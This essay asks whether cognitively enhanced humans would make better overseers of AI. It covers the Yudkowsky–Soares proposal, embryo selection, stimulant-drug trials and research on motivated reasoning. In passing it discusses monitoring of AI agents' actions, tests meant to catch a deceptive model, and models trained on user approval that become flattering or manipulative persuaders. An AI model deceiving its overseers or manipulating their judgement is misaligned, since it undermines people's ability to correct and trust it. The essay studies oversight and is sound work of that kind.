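# Would cognitively enhanced humans make more trustworthy overseers of AI?

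## The proposal, and what an overseer of AI must be trusted to do

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people judge, approve or correct what AI systems do, and decide how companies and governments train and use those systems. Cognitive enhancement means using biological, pharmacological or technical means to raise a person's mental ability above what it would otherwise be. Some writers on AI risk argue that if AI systems are becoming too capable for people to supervise, people should become more capable. In this debate, an overseer is anyone who does the supervising, from a contractor rating chatbot answers to a minister deciding what the army may do with a model. An enhanced overseer is an overseer who has undergone cognitive enhancement. Using AI tools does not by itself count as enhancement.

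Supervising AI is quickly getting harder. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code contributions at Anthropic, the American company that makes it, in September 2026, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported the company's estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, though no part of the measured work ran fully without people. About 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks step by step) were working on the company's main internal platform at any moment that month. Anthropic screened every action before it took effect, making more than a billion decisions and blocking about one action in 47,000. That works out at about 370 decisions a second, faster than any human staff could read, however clever they were, and roughly 700 blocked actions a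 day.

People can at least check samples, but sampling does not help when an overseer examines a piece of work and cannot tell whether it is good. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI), Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) point out that present systems solve expert-level problems yet fail in ways that people do not expect. Getting such a system to behave involves human judgement at every stage: people choose training data, state which of two answers they prefer, audit the system and monitor it at work. Poor judgement at any of these stages affects the resulting system.

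### What Yudkowsky and Soares propose

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, are among the best-known advocates of enhancement as an answer. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argued that a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone if companies built it with anything like present methods. Their proposal is in the book's online supplement, on a page titled *Why would making humans smarter help?* The argument there starts from the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems that reliably pursue what people would want them to pursue.

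Yudkowsky and Soares think this problem is solvable but that people are nowhere near solving it. Worse, they think, a person's belief that they have a solution is not yet good evidence that they do. They also think that handing the problem to AI would not help. An AI able to solve a problem that defeats the best human researchers would already be smart enough to be dangerous, and nobody could check its answer, because researchers have no known correct solutions to train it on or compare its proposals with. The remaining option, in their view, is for smarter people to work on the problem.

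Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemy as an analogy. Feeling that one has learned to turn lead into gold ought to be different from knowing enough nuclear physics to do it, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Scientists still cling to pet theories until experiments force them to let go. This usually does little harm because they can try again, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that with superintelligence they could not. They cite Einstein as evidence that people can do better, since he reached general relativity by thinking hard about slight evidence, long before anyone could watch the clocks on satellites drift. In their view, people raised "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising or falling for confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). Such people would still make plenty of mistakes,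 but they would no longer be systematically overconfident, and would succeed whenever they expected to.

This is a more particular claim than "clever people solve hard problems", and some arithmetic with invented figures shows why it has to be. Suppose that one in a hundred schemes for aligning a superintelligence would work, and that a researcher always recognises a working scheme but also accepts one in ten of the duds. Out of 1,000 schemes, the researcher accepts 10 good ones and 99 bad ones, so an accepted scheme works about 9% of the time. Now suppose the researcher becomes ten times better at inventing schemes, so that one in ten works, but no better at judging them. They accept 100 good schemes and 90 bad ones, so an accepted scheme works about 53% of the time, which is little better than even odds when everyone's life is at stake. The figure rises to 92% only if the researcher also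 gets better at rejecting duds, accepting one in a hundred instead of one in ten.

The proposal therefore depends on ability bringing self-criticism with it, and the history of genius does not settle whether it does. Isaac Newton was surely a step or two beyond most natural philosophers of his day, yet he spent decades on alchemy. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years on an unsuccessful search for a unified field theory. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that neither man stood high enough on the scale. That reply fits their wording, but it also makes the claim hard to test on anyone now alive.

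Summaries of the proposal tend to omit that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop frontier AI development first. They write that enhancement can't run alongside that development, because the upgraded researchers would need years or decades and could not win a six-year race against the rest of the industry. Adding a few enhanced supervisors to an AI company would therefore be a different plan. Meanwhile, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR attributed much of the speed-up to AI's own help.

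They call it "very uncertain" whether anything like this plan would work, though biotech researchers have told them of promising approaches. They present it as the most hopeful of several options that deserve funding. They expect modestly enhanced people to pose no major alignment problem of their own because, they say, humans come "pre-aligned" with ordinary prosocial motives (the wish to help others and not to harm them).

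A companion page, *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, argues that smarter people might help even if they failed to solve alignment. They might design better treaties, policies and professional rules. They might also speed up science and medicine so much that the case for rushing to superhuman AI would weaken. The page invites biologists, funders and policymakers to get in touch.

### Three different jobs

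The fallback is a different job, because negotiating a treaty takes different abilities from finding a theory of aligned minds. Neither has much in common with routinely reviewing an AI agent's work. Talk of "smarter overseers" conflates solving the alignment problem, checking individual AI outputs, and holding authority over how AI is used. An enhancement that makes a person better suited to one of these may not help with the others.

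Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe much of the research needed to solve the alignment problem as "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They are criticising the plan to have AI agents do this research, but human researchers face the same tasks. Nobody can measure directly whether a system is aligned, so researchers measure stand-ins. Suppose a researcher has two tests for deception, a set of questions that probes a model's honesty and a tool that reads the model's internal activity, and each misses a deceptive model one time in ten. If the tests fail for unrelated reasons, a deceptive model gets past both one time in a hundred. If the same quirk defeats both, it gets past them one time in ten, and the second test has added nothing. The researcher has to judge which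 case is closer to the truth, perhaps with no further experiment to help. Inventing the tests takes originality, but it takes a different quality to doubt them when every colleague would like the good news to be true. In most sciences others would eventually catch a mistake here, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned AI before anyone did.

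Checking individual outputs is more routine work, and it is continuous. A reviewer might read an AI agent's plan for a practical task and judge whether carrying it out would be dangerous. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested 416 online raters on this task and similar ones, such as spotting when a model was lying, with 3,957 items in all. Committees of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and a Claude model 65.3%. The scores were close partly because the researchers chose tasks on which a screening model had scored below 70%. The difference in their mistakes matters more, because a human check is justified by items like the 12.7% that the people got right and the AI got wrong.

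Some raters had help from an AI that split each question into parts and filled in most of the answers. Their overall accuracy was 64.5%, slightly higher than without help. But on the questions that the AI model (Google's Gemini, in this comparison) got wrong by itself, accuracy was 21.8% with help and 36.2% without. On the unsafe plans it was 84.9% with help and 89.7% without. The researchers cannot show that they assigned raters to the conditions at random, so the help may not have caused the whole difference. Still, the pattern suggests that the job demands patience, knowledge of the subject, and the ability to judge independently when a plausible answer is already on the screen.

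Errors in checking matter more when people make the same ones. Companies commonly train models by having people compare answers, then pushing the model towards the sort of answer they preferred. If each rater is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of 25 about 98%. Adding raters reduces random error but not an error that they all share, so if every rater has a weakness for flattery, a thousand raters will train the model to flatter. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a page of the institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of such systematic error.

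An overseer must also be trusted to use authority well. Europa Press reported that Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The company added that its data arrive with a delay, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after the fact. Somebody has to decide when the definition is met and what the company will then do. That decision fell due in the weeks when Anthropic was preparing what Chan and Huamani describe as possibly the biggest initial public offering ever. None of this implies misconduct, but whoever decides must be willing to reach an expensive conclusion and say so openly. It is not obvious that thirty more IQ points would make a person more willing to do that.

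Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision, and greater ability would relieve some more than others. Enhancement is most promising for expertise-limited verification, where the overseer does not know enough to check the work, because an abler person learns faster and follows longer arguments. It seems similarly promising for limited counterfactual reasoning, which is difficulty working out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Enhancement would help only a little with limited attention and throughput, because a person who reads twice as fast can still read only a tiny fraction of a billion decisions. It would not help with plural and contested values, because intelligence does not settle whose values should count. Whether it would help with biased and context-sensitive judgement is an open question, and most of the dispute about enhancement concerns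 this bottleneck.

### Four things to ask of a trustworthy overseer

Trustworthiness is too vague to test directly, but one can test the four properties that make it up: judging evidence fairly, knowing when one may be wrong, resisting manipulation, and using power honestly.

A fair judge holds welcome and unwelcome evidence to the same standard. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one with the best support. An experimenter can look for it by asking people to grade the methods of two equally good studies, one that supports what they already believe and one that contradicts it, and checking whether they give both the same grade, as a fair judge would.

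Psychologists test whether people know when they may be wrong by measuring calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty are correct. But a person can be well calibrated without being able to tell which answers are wrong. Someone who knows that they get 60% of such questions right can say "60%" every time and be perfectly calibrated. An overseer also needs to be less confident about the particular answers that are wrong, because those are the ones to send back.

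Resisting manipulation means keeping a sound judgement when a skilled persuader argues against it. An AI can become such a persuader without anyone intending it. Users prefer fluent, agreeable and confident-sounding outputs even when these make them less sceptical, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), so a company that trains on users' approval may end up with a persuasive model. A proper test has the AI argue for true claims as well as false ones, because a person whom no argument can move would do very well on the false claims but be useless as an overseer.

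Honesty with power shows in what people do when they could gain by lying or overstepping their authority and nobody is watching. Questionnaires measure it poorly because dishonest people can lie on them. Researchers do better with tasks in which participants can cheat for money unseen, or with records of how people have behaved in office.

These properties need not rise together. An able reasoner is better at finding flaws in an argument, but someone who looks for flaws only in unwelcome arguments will defend a false belief better than a less able person could. The hypothesis of motivated reflection holds that better reasoners show more motivated reasoning for this reason. It may be false, but nothing in the idea of intelligence rules it out. A person can also have one of the other properties without another. A successful swindler may have an excellent sense of what he does and does not know.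 An incorruptible official may believe anyone who speaks fluently. A person can weigh every document in a file fairly and never suspect that somebody chose which documents went in.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect greater ability to bring two of the four, fair judgement and self-knowledge. For honesty, they rely on shared human motives, choosing visibly altruistic people, and well-designed institutions. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* adds the hope that people can tell who is actually kind. They do not discuss manipulation by AI separately. This is consistent with their plan, since there would be fewer AIs with superhuman powers of persuasion if frontier development had halted. The omission would be serious if enhanced overseers worked alongside advancing AI systems.

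### How psychologists measure ability and thinking style

The evidence on these questions comes mostly from psychology, whose oldest measure is of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as completing visual patterns, and general intelligence is what the scores have in common. Psychologists usually report it as IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

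A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. IQ scores follow a bell-shaped curve, so about 68% of people score within one standard deviation of the average, between 85 and 115. About 2.3% score above 130, two standard deviations up, about one in 740 above 145, and about one in 31,000 above 160. An IQ score therefore gives a person's rank among other people, rather than measuring an amount as a weighing scale does. Test makers calibrate the scale by testing a few thousand people, so at the far end they have few or no people to compare. "One or two steps" beyond Einstein has no agreed IQ value, and no existing test could confirm that someone had reached that level.

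The correlation between ability and another trait, written *r*, measures how closely the two go together on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, they rise together exactly in proportion. At 0, a straight-line relationship gives no help in predicting one from the other, and at −1, one falls exactly in proportion as the other rises. Suppose that IQ and fairness in judging evidence correlated at 0.3, which is fairly strong for psychology. Overseers selected only for having an IQ of 130, two standard deviations above average, would then be on average 0.6 standard deviations above average in fairness, higher than about 73% of the population. But about one in four of them would still be less fair than the average person.

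A correlation between ability and judgement across people also does not establish that raising one person's ability would improve their judgement. More able people may judge better because ability improves judgement, or because they tend to have had more schooling. If schooling is the reason, a treatment that raised only ability would not change their judgement.

Three narrower measures appear throughout this research. Numeracy is skill at understanding and using numbers. A typical question is how many people out of 1,000 will fall ill if the risk is 10%. Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a tempting first answer and override it. Suppose a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. Most people first think the pen costs 20 cents, but then the notebook alone would cost $2.20. The correct answer is 10 cents. Researchers often treat scores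 on such puzzles as the measure of "analytical thinking", although the puzzles require arithmetic and so partly measure numeracy.

Need for cognition, a disposition rather than an ability, is how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking. Psychologists measure it by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I like tasks that take a lot of thought". Someone can love hard thinking without being good at it. A treatment that raised the IQ of a very capable person who avoids hard thinking might not make them avoid it any less.

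## Choose the enhancement: methods, likely gains and side effects

No pill or device on sale in 2026 makes a healthy adult much more intelligent. Stimulant drugs work within hours, but they mostly raise alertness and effort. The methods that might raise general intelligence by a useful amount act on embryos, so any gains would take until the children grow up. *New cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that asks for more funding for such work, dismisses most ways of amplifying human intelligence as unpromising. It backs reprogenetics, biotechnology that lets parents make genetic choices for their future children.

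### Choosing among embryos

In in vitro fertilisation (IVF), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. With embryo selection, a laboratory first reads each embryo's DNA and calculates a polygenic score, a sum over very many genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it is associated with IQ in large samples of adults. The parents then pick the embryo with the highest score. Selection doesn't alter any DNA, so the couple could have had the same child by chance.

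The expected gain over picking an embryo at random is roughly:

gain in IQ points = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here n is the number of embryos, and E(n) is the expected highest value among n random draws from a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. E(n) is 1.16 for five draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. R² is the share of the variance in IQ (the square of its standard deviation) that the score explains. The formula halves R² because one couple's embryos are siblings, and the genetic variance among siblings is about half that among unrelated people.

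Suppose a couple has ten embryos and a score that explains 10% of the variance. The siblings' predicted IQs then have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.35 points. The best of ten should be 1.54 standard deviations above the average, a gain of about 5 points. Adding more embryos raises the gain slowly, since going from ten to twenty only increases E(n) from 1.54 to 1.87. Improving the score also has diminishing returns, since it has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain.

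That 10% is close to what published scores achieve. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*, report that the best scores predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. But scores predict differences between siblings less well. Parents with high scores tend to pass on their variants and also provide a home full of books, so a comparison of unrelated people attributes some of the books' effect to the variants. Siblings share the home, so comparing them removes this error. Lin and colleagues report that family-level effects of this sort are strongest for cognitive and educational traits. If a score's effect within families is 80% of its effect in the population, the 5 points shrink to about 4.

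*Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 overview of the companies in this market, explains that they therefore need to check their scores on pairs of siblings, because their customers are comparing genomes from one family. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* (2026), the American start-up Nucleus Genomics tested its model, which uses about 7 million variants, on some 40,000 siblings of European ancestry, and the model explained about 19% of the variation in cognitive ability that the company considered. For ten embryos, Nucleus gives an expected difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest and the lowest score, but few parents would otherwise have picked the lowest. The company's figure for the highest-scoring embryo against an average one is 7.2 points, almost exactly what the formula gives for an R² of 0.19.

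The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his co-author Carl Shulman were more generous a decade earlier. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, put the gain from the best of ten at about 11.5 points. They assumed that siblings' predicted IQs would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which takes a score that explains half of all the variance in IQ. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the technology of 2016 and 2017, used a lower ceiling. It estimated that common variants could explain about a third of the variance in the intelligence scores then available, which limits the best of ten to about 9 points. The formula gives these gains for each assumption:

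| Share of IQ variance explained | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, about the level of published scores | 3.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
| 19%, the figure from Nucleus | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33%, the ceiling for common variants | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
| 50%, Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

The column for a hundred embryos is hypothetical, because an IVF cycle yields far fewer. Many couples have three or four usable embryos, and the one with the highest score may not implant. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical essay, starts from the same two quantities, the variance within families and the accuracy of the score within them. It concludes that selecting for a continuous trait such as IQ has limited use, although selecting against some diseases can lower their risk considerably.

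All these gains are predictions. Nobody has followed a group of selected children and tested them, so no gain from embryo selection has yet been measured. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body in the United States, found that Nucleus's evidence did not show the company could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Radar Digital reports that the company disagreed and said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine had said in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacked the evidence of efficacy and safety needed to offer it as a clinical service. Even without such evidence, parents paid up to $50,000 in 2025 for services that included promises to screen embryos for IQ, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by a UC Davis magazine. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps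 parents* described Nucleus in December 2026 as still offering predictions of intelligence.

The advertising ruling and the company's arithmetic are compatible. Selecting embryos by score can raise the children's average and still often result in choosing the wrong embryo, because a score with an R² of 0.19 does not explain most of the difference between two siblings.

A commenter on *New cause area* points out that an enhanced human born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Nucleus launched its embryo service in June 2025, so its first customers' children could start research around 2050. Leading a field or holding authority over an AI company usually takes another decade or more.

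### Larger genetic gains

Iterated embryo selection would in theory allow larger gains than choosing among one couple's embryos. Technicians would select the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. Several generations of selection would take a fraction of the time one person takes to grow up. The forum article *Iterated embryo selection* says the method could theoretically raise heritable traits by several standard deviations. If each round added 7 points, seven rounds would add about 49. The true gain would be lower, because each round uses up some of the genetic variation and makes the embryos less genetically similar to the people whose data researchers used to train the score.

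The main obstacle is making usable human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom thought embryo selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, but that combining it with stem-cell-derived eggs and sperm could allow very large changes if the technique worked in humans. Even after a breakthrough, a cautious society would want to see a few healthy children born this way before permitting many more, who would then need to grow up. *New cause area* uses a similar timescale, comparing a world that gets strong enhancement in 40 years with one that gets it in 50.

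Germline editing changes DNA in an embryo, or in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so that the change appears throughout the child's body and the child can pass it on. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos, which he had edited to try to make the children resistant to HIV. A court in China later sent him to prison. In September 2026 researchers were still working on safety. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports on Origin Genomics, a New York company that is testing its method for repairing disease genes in cells. The company aims to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

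Repairing a single broken gene is much easier than raising intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants that each have a tiny effect. If each edit added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 45 points would take 225 edits. If each edit had a 1% chance of causing a harmful error, about 90% of embryos would have at least one. With a 0.1% chance per edit, about 20% would. Editors would also need to know which variants cause higher intelligence, whereas a polygenic score can use variants that sit near the causal ones. No one has measured a gain in intelligence from germline editing, and it would take at least 20 to 25 years for an edited child to grow up, plus the time needed to solve these problems.

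Editing adults' brains would avoid the wait for children to grow up. But the editing machinery would have to reach billions of neurons, and many of the relevant genes may have their effect while the brain is forming.

Both routes also need public consent. *Iterated embryo selection* cites surveys that found between 13% and 28% approval for testing embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom compare these figures to attitudes towards IVF before the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Approval of IVF rose sharply after the birth.

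### How far short of the proposal

Yudkowsky and Soares want people "one or two steps" above Einstein and von Neumann. If those two had IQs of 160 and a step is one standard deviation, or 15 points, the target is roughly 175 to 190. For a couple whose children would average 130 without selection, selection would have to add 45 to 60 points. Choosing the best of ten embryos adds about 7, so selection as companies now sell it is too weak by a factor of six or more. Better polygenic scores can't close the gap, since even Shulman and Bostrom's assumption gives a gain of only 11.5 points.

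A small average gain can greatly increase the number of people at the top. If everyone born in a generation gained 7 IQ points, the share above 160 would rise more than sixfold, from one in 31,000 to about one in 4,900. These are the people best placed to work on hard problems, and *New cause area* bases its case largely on the benefit of having more exceptionally smart people. That is a reasonable argument for enhancement in general, but a weaker one for enhancing overseers, because an employer can already look for someone above 160. If the bell curve holds that far out, the United States has about 11,000 of them. Ordinary embryo selection would slowly enlarge this group, but it wouldn't produce the new kind of person the proposal asks for. Only iterated selection or very extensive editing could do that, and neither exists for humans.

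The same applies to cheaper ways of raising IQ. Another commenter on the post argues that preventing lead poisoning costs less than a dollar per IQ point. That may be an excellent use of money, but it only prevents children from losing ability and cannot take anyone past the existing range.

### Stimulant drugs

Drugs are the only enhancement an AI company could try on its present staff, because adults can already take them. The usual candidates are methylphenidate (sold as Ritalin), dextroamphetamine and modafinil. Doctors prescribe the first two mainly for attention disorders and the third for narcolepsy. All three drugs act on chemical messengers in the brain such as dopamine, and a dose wears off within a day.

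*Pills or Push-Ups?*, a review, finds that modafinil consistently improves attention in both rested and tired people, while its effects on memory are less clear. Modafinil and methylphenidate both appear to help low performers more than high performers, and modafinil may impair creative and flexible thinking. These drugs therefore seem less promising for people already chosen for their ability, especially if their work is to invent theories.

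Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tested all three drugs on a hard problem, in which participants had to fill a knapsack with the most valuable combination of items that stayed under a weight limit. Random trial and error works poorly on such problems because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of items. Forty people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions at least a week apart and took a different treatment each time: 30 mg of methylphenidate, 15 mg of dextroamphetamine, 200 mg of modafinil or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which treatment was given. In each session, participants tried eight knapsacks twice, with up to four minutes per attempt.

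The drugs made people work harder. Participants spent about 29 seconds longer on each attempt with methylphenidate and 19 seconds longer with dextroamphetamine, and they moved six or seven more items in and out of the knapsack. The increases with modafinil were smaller and could have been due to chance. But the extra effort did not improve the results. Participants found the best solution about half the time overall, and the drugs did not significantly change that. The average value of their knapsacks fell slightly. Every drug reduced the value gained per move, by about as much as making the puzzle 1.5 points harder on a scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were searching less systematically.

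More worrying for the selection of overseers, people who gained more value per move than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, and those below average tended to rise above it. The correlation between a person's standing on placebo and on the drug was −0.55 for modafinil, −0.43 for methylphenidate and −0.21 for dextroamphetamine. This result should be replicated before anyone relies on it, because the sample was small and each person took each drug only once. Individual results under methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also went in opposite directions, which is odd for two drugs that work in similar ways. The loss in quality per move is better supported, since it appeared with all three drugs.

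A drug can also change how well people think they are doing. In *Self-Monitoring Cognitive Performance During Sleep-Deprivation*, Baranski and Pigeau (1997) kept people awake and working for 64 hours and gave them 300 mg of modafinil, 20 mg of dextroamphetamine or a placebo. *Modafinil, d-amphetamine and placebo during 64 hours of sustained mental work* (1995), a companion report, describes 41 military subjects who took their treatment on three occasions. Participants judged visual displays, did difficult mental addition and assessed their own performance, which the researchers compared with their actual results. People on the placebo got worse as the hours passed but were aware of it, and those on dextroamphetamine also judged their performance accurately. Those on modafinil overestimated how well they were doing, most of all two to four hours after a dose.

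Rested people seem to avoid most of this. *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004) describes a double-blind study in which 18 rested adults took both a placebo and a similar dose of modafinil. The drug improved reaction time, motivation and vigilance. When participants rated their confidence in each answer, they were well calibrated with and without the drug. When they assessed their performance on whole tasks, they tended towards overconfidence on modafinil. This tendency was not statistically significant, but a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest effect.

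Later work on tired people mostly fits the earlier result. In a randomised driving-simulator trial, *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving*, modafinil helped sleep-deprived drivers keep to their lane but improved their reaction time less, and it may have made them overconfident on short trips. In *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, participants tended to think it safer to fly an aircraft after modafinil than after a placebo. This is weaker evidence of overconfidence, because a drug that keeps a tired pilot alert may make the flight safer.

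Drugs might still suit the routine part of the job. Someone who reads logs of AI agents for eight hours has to stay vigilant while bored. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"*, a review of stimulants, cites work in which methylphenidate made students more interested in monotonous mathematical exercises. But the obvious time to take a stimulant is the third night of an emergency, when an exhausted overseer has to decide whether to shut a system down. That situation is the closest to the conditions in which modafinil made people overrate themselves.

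### Brain stimulation and implants

Brain stimulation sends a weak electric current or magnetic pulses through the skull to make groups of neurons more or less likely to fire. Experimenters have reported better scores on particular tests of memory or attention, but results vary a good deal between laboratories, and gains on a practised task often don't carry over to other tasks. No one has shown that stimulation produces a lasting rise in the general intelligence of healthy adults. If someone discovered a reliable method, adults could use it as soon as trials were complete, but the timing of such a discovery is unpredictable.

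A brain-computer interface records neural activity and translates it into commands for a machine. Some devices also stimulate the brain. In trials in the 2020s, people with paralysis have used implants to move a cursor or produce speech. This is a great gain for someone who can't speak, but it restores abilities that most people already have. Sending commands faster would not help a healthy overseer tell whether a safety argument is sound.

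More ambitious designs would connect the brain to an AI model. Most of the extra ability would then be in the model, so the overseer would resemble an ordinary overseer with an AI assistant, but the connection would be harder to undo because it requires brain surgery. It would also be harder to tell whether a judgement came from the overseer or the model. No gain in reasoning has been measured in healthy users, so there is no sound basis for predicting when implants could provide enhancement.

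### Side effects on character

Many genetic variants affect more than one trait, so parents who select for intelligence will shift other traits too. Geneticists measure how closely the genetic influences on two traits overlap with a genetic correlation. A commenter on *New cause area* worried that variants for high intelligence also bring introversion and mental disorders, and would make people less happy and less collaborative. The author replied that the main known overlap of this kind is with autism, with a genetic correlation of about 0.2, and that intelligence tends to go with a lower risk of other psychiatric conditions.

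A correlation of 0.2 has little effect at present gains, but a side effect too small to notice in the first selected children could become common among people with the gains that the proposal needs. Suppose a condition affects 1% of people and has a heritability of 80% (the share of the variance in risk that genes account for), and that genes account for half of the variance in IQ. Selecting for 7 extra IQ points would raise the condition's frequency to about 1.4%. Selecting for 45 points would raise it to about 6%, if the correlation still held for gains that large. Autism should not count against an overseer, and some autistic people would be very good at the work.

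Scores for education have different side effects. Staying at school and university takes persistence and a tolerance for institutions as well as intelligence, so a score trained on years of schooling also picks up variants linked to those traits. The genetic influences on education that intelligence does not explain are associated with conscientiousness and openness to new experience, but also with a higher risk of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. Children selected on education would therefore differ somewhat in personality and psychiatric risk from children selected on test scores, even if both groups had the same average IQ.

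*New cause area* suggests that parents could select against unwanted traits at the same time. Alternatively, geneticists could leave variants with known side effects out of the score. Both approaches have drawbacks. If a couple gives equal weight to IQ and a second, unrelated trait, the expected gain on each falls by about 30%, which would reduce a 7-point IQ gain to 5 points. Another commenter wants moral enhancement to accompany any cognitive enhancement, fearing "unaligned" superintelligent humans. But selecting for a trait requires a score, which has to be built from good measurements of that trait in hundreds of thousands of people. IQ tests can provide these for intelligence, but nobody has measured honesty when holding power, or willingness to abandon a favourite theory, on anything like that scale. Selection for intelligence would therefore affect those traits only through whatever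 correlations they have with intelligence, and large gains might also change what a person values.

### Reasoning from natural differences

To answer questions such as whether abler people make better overseers, psychologists have mostly compared people who differ naturally. Enhancement would instead change an existing person or cause a different child to be born. Evidence about natural differences applies more to one of these cases than to the other.

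An adult with a high IQ has usually had it since childhood and has spent decades learning when their quick answers are right. A child from a selected embryo would have a similar history, so studies of naturally able people are a fair guide to the effects of embryo selection. They are a poorer guide to a 40-year-old who recently gained 20 IQ points and still has their old habits. Even the selected child might grow up more overconfident than a naturally able one if their parents let it be known that they had paid for a genius who would help save the world.

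Drug trials avoid the problem of separate histories by comparing each person with themselves. Their results so far suggest that improving one ability may not improve the others. In the knapsack experiment, participants tried harder on the drugs but searched less effectively. Bowman and colleagues also gave them standard laboratory tests, including tests of reaction time and working memory. Neither participants' scores on those tests nor the drugs' effects on the scores predicted how the drugs would affect their work on the knapsacks. A company that approved an enhancement because it improved scores on quick attention tests could miss a decline in the work it cared about.

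There is also little evidence about people at the top of the IQ scale. A random sample of 1,000 people will most likely include nobody above 160. When researchers report that some kind of judgement improves with ability, they have fitted a line to people between about 70 and 130. Their data can't show whether the trend continues, flattens or reverses above that range. People at 190 might reason as fair-mindedly as Yudkowsky and Soares hope, but the lack of evidence gives no reason to expect it.

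Comparing siblings would give better evidence within the normal range. Children inherit their parents' variants by chance, so comparing a sibling who has a high polygenic score with one who has a low score is close to a randomised experiment in raising ability from conception. Researchers already use this design to check scores for IQ, and could also test the same siblings for fairness in judging evidence, calibration or cheating. If ability affects fairness strongly enough to produce a correlation of 0.3 between them, and the score explains 19% of the variance in IQ, a study would need roughly 700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, and more pairs if the fairness test were noisy. An ordinary research grant could fund this, and the results would be available decades before the first selected children could work as overseers.

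## Test whether higher ability reduces motivated reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising. Nobody can test such people, but psychologists have studied whether people of higher ability within the ordinary range show less motivated reasoning. The most famous experiment found that they showed more, but most attempts to repeat that result have failed. Few studies, however, have found that higher ability makes the bias much smaller.

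### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, asked 1,111 American adults to interpret the results of an invented study. In one version, medical researchers had tested a new cream for skin rashes. Some patients used the cream and others did not, and after two weeks the researchers counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Yu and Opfer (2024), who reused the problem in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, give its four numbers:

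| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

The correct answer is that the cream made things worse, because 75% of the 298 users got better, against 84% of the 128 non-users. Participants did not see the last column, and without it the cream looks good, because 223 is far more than both 75 and 107. These raw counts are misleading because more than twice as many people used the cream as went without it. Some participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the cream looked harmful at first glance but was actually helpful.

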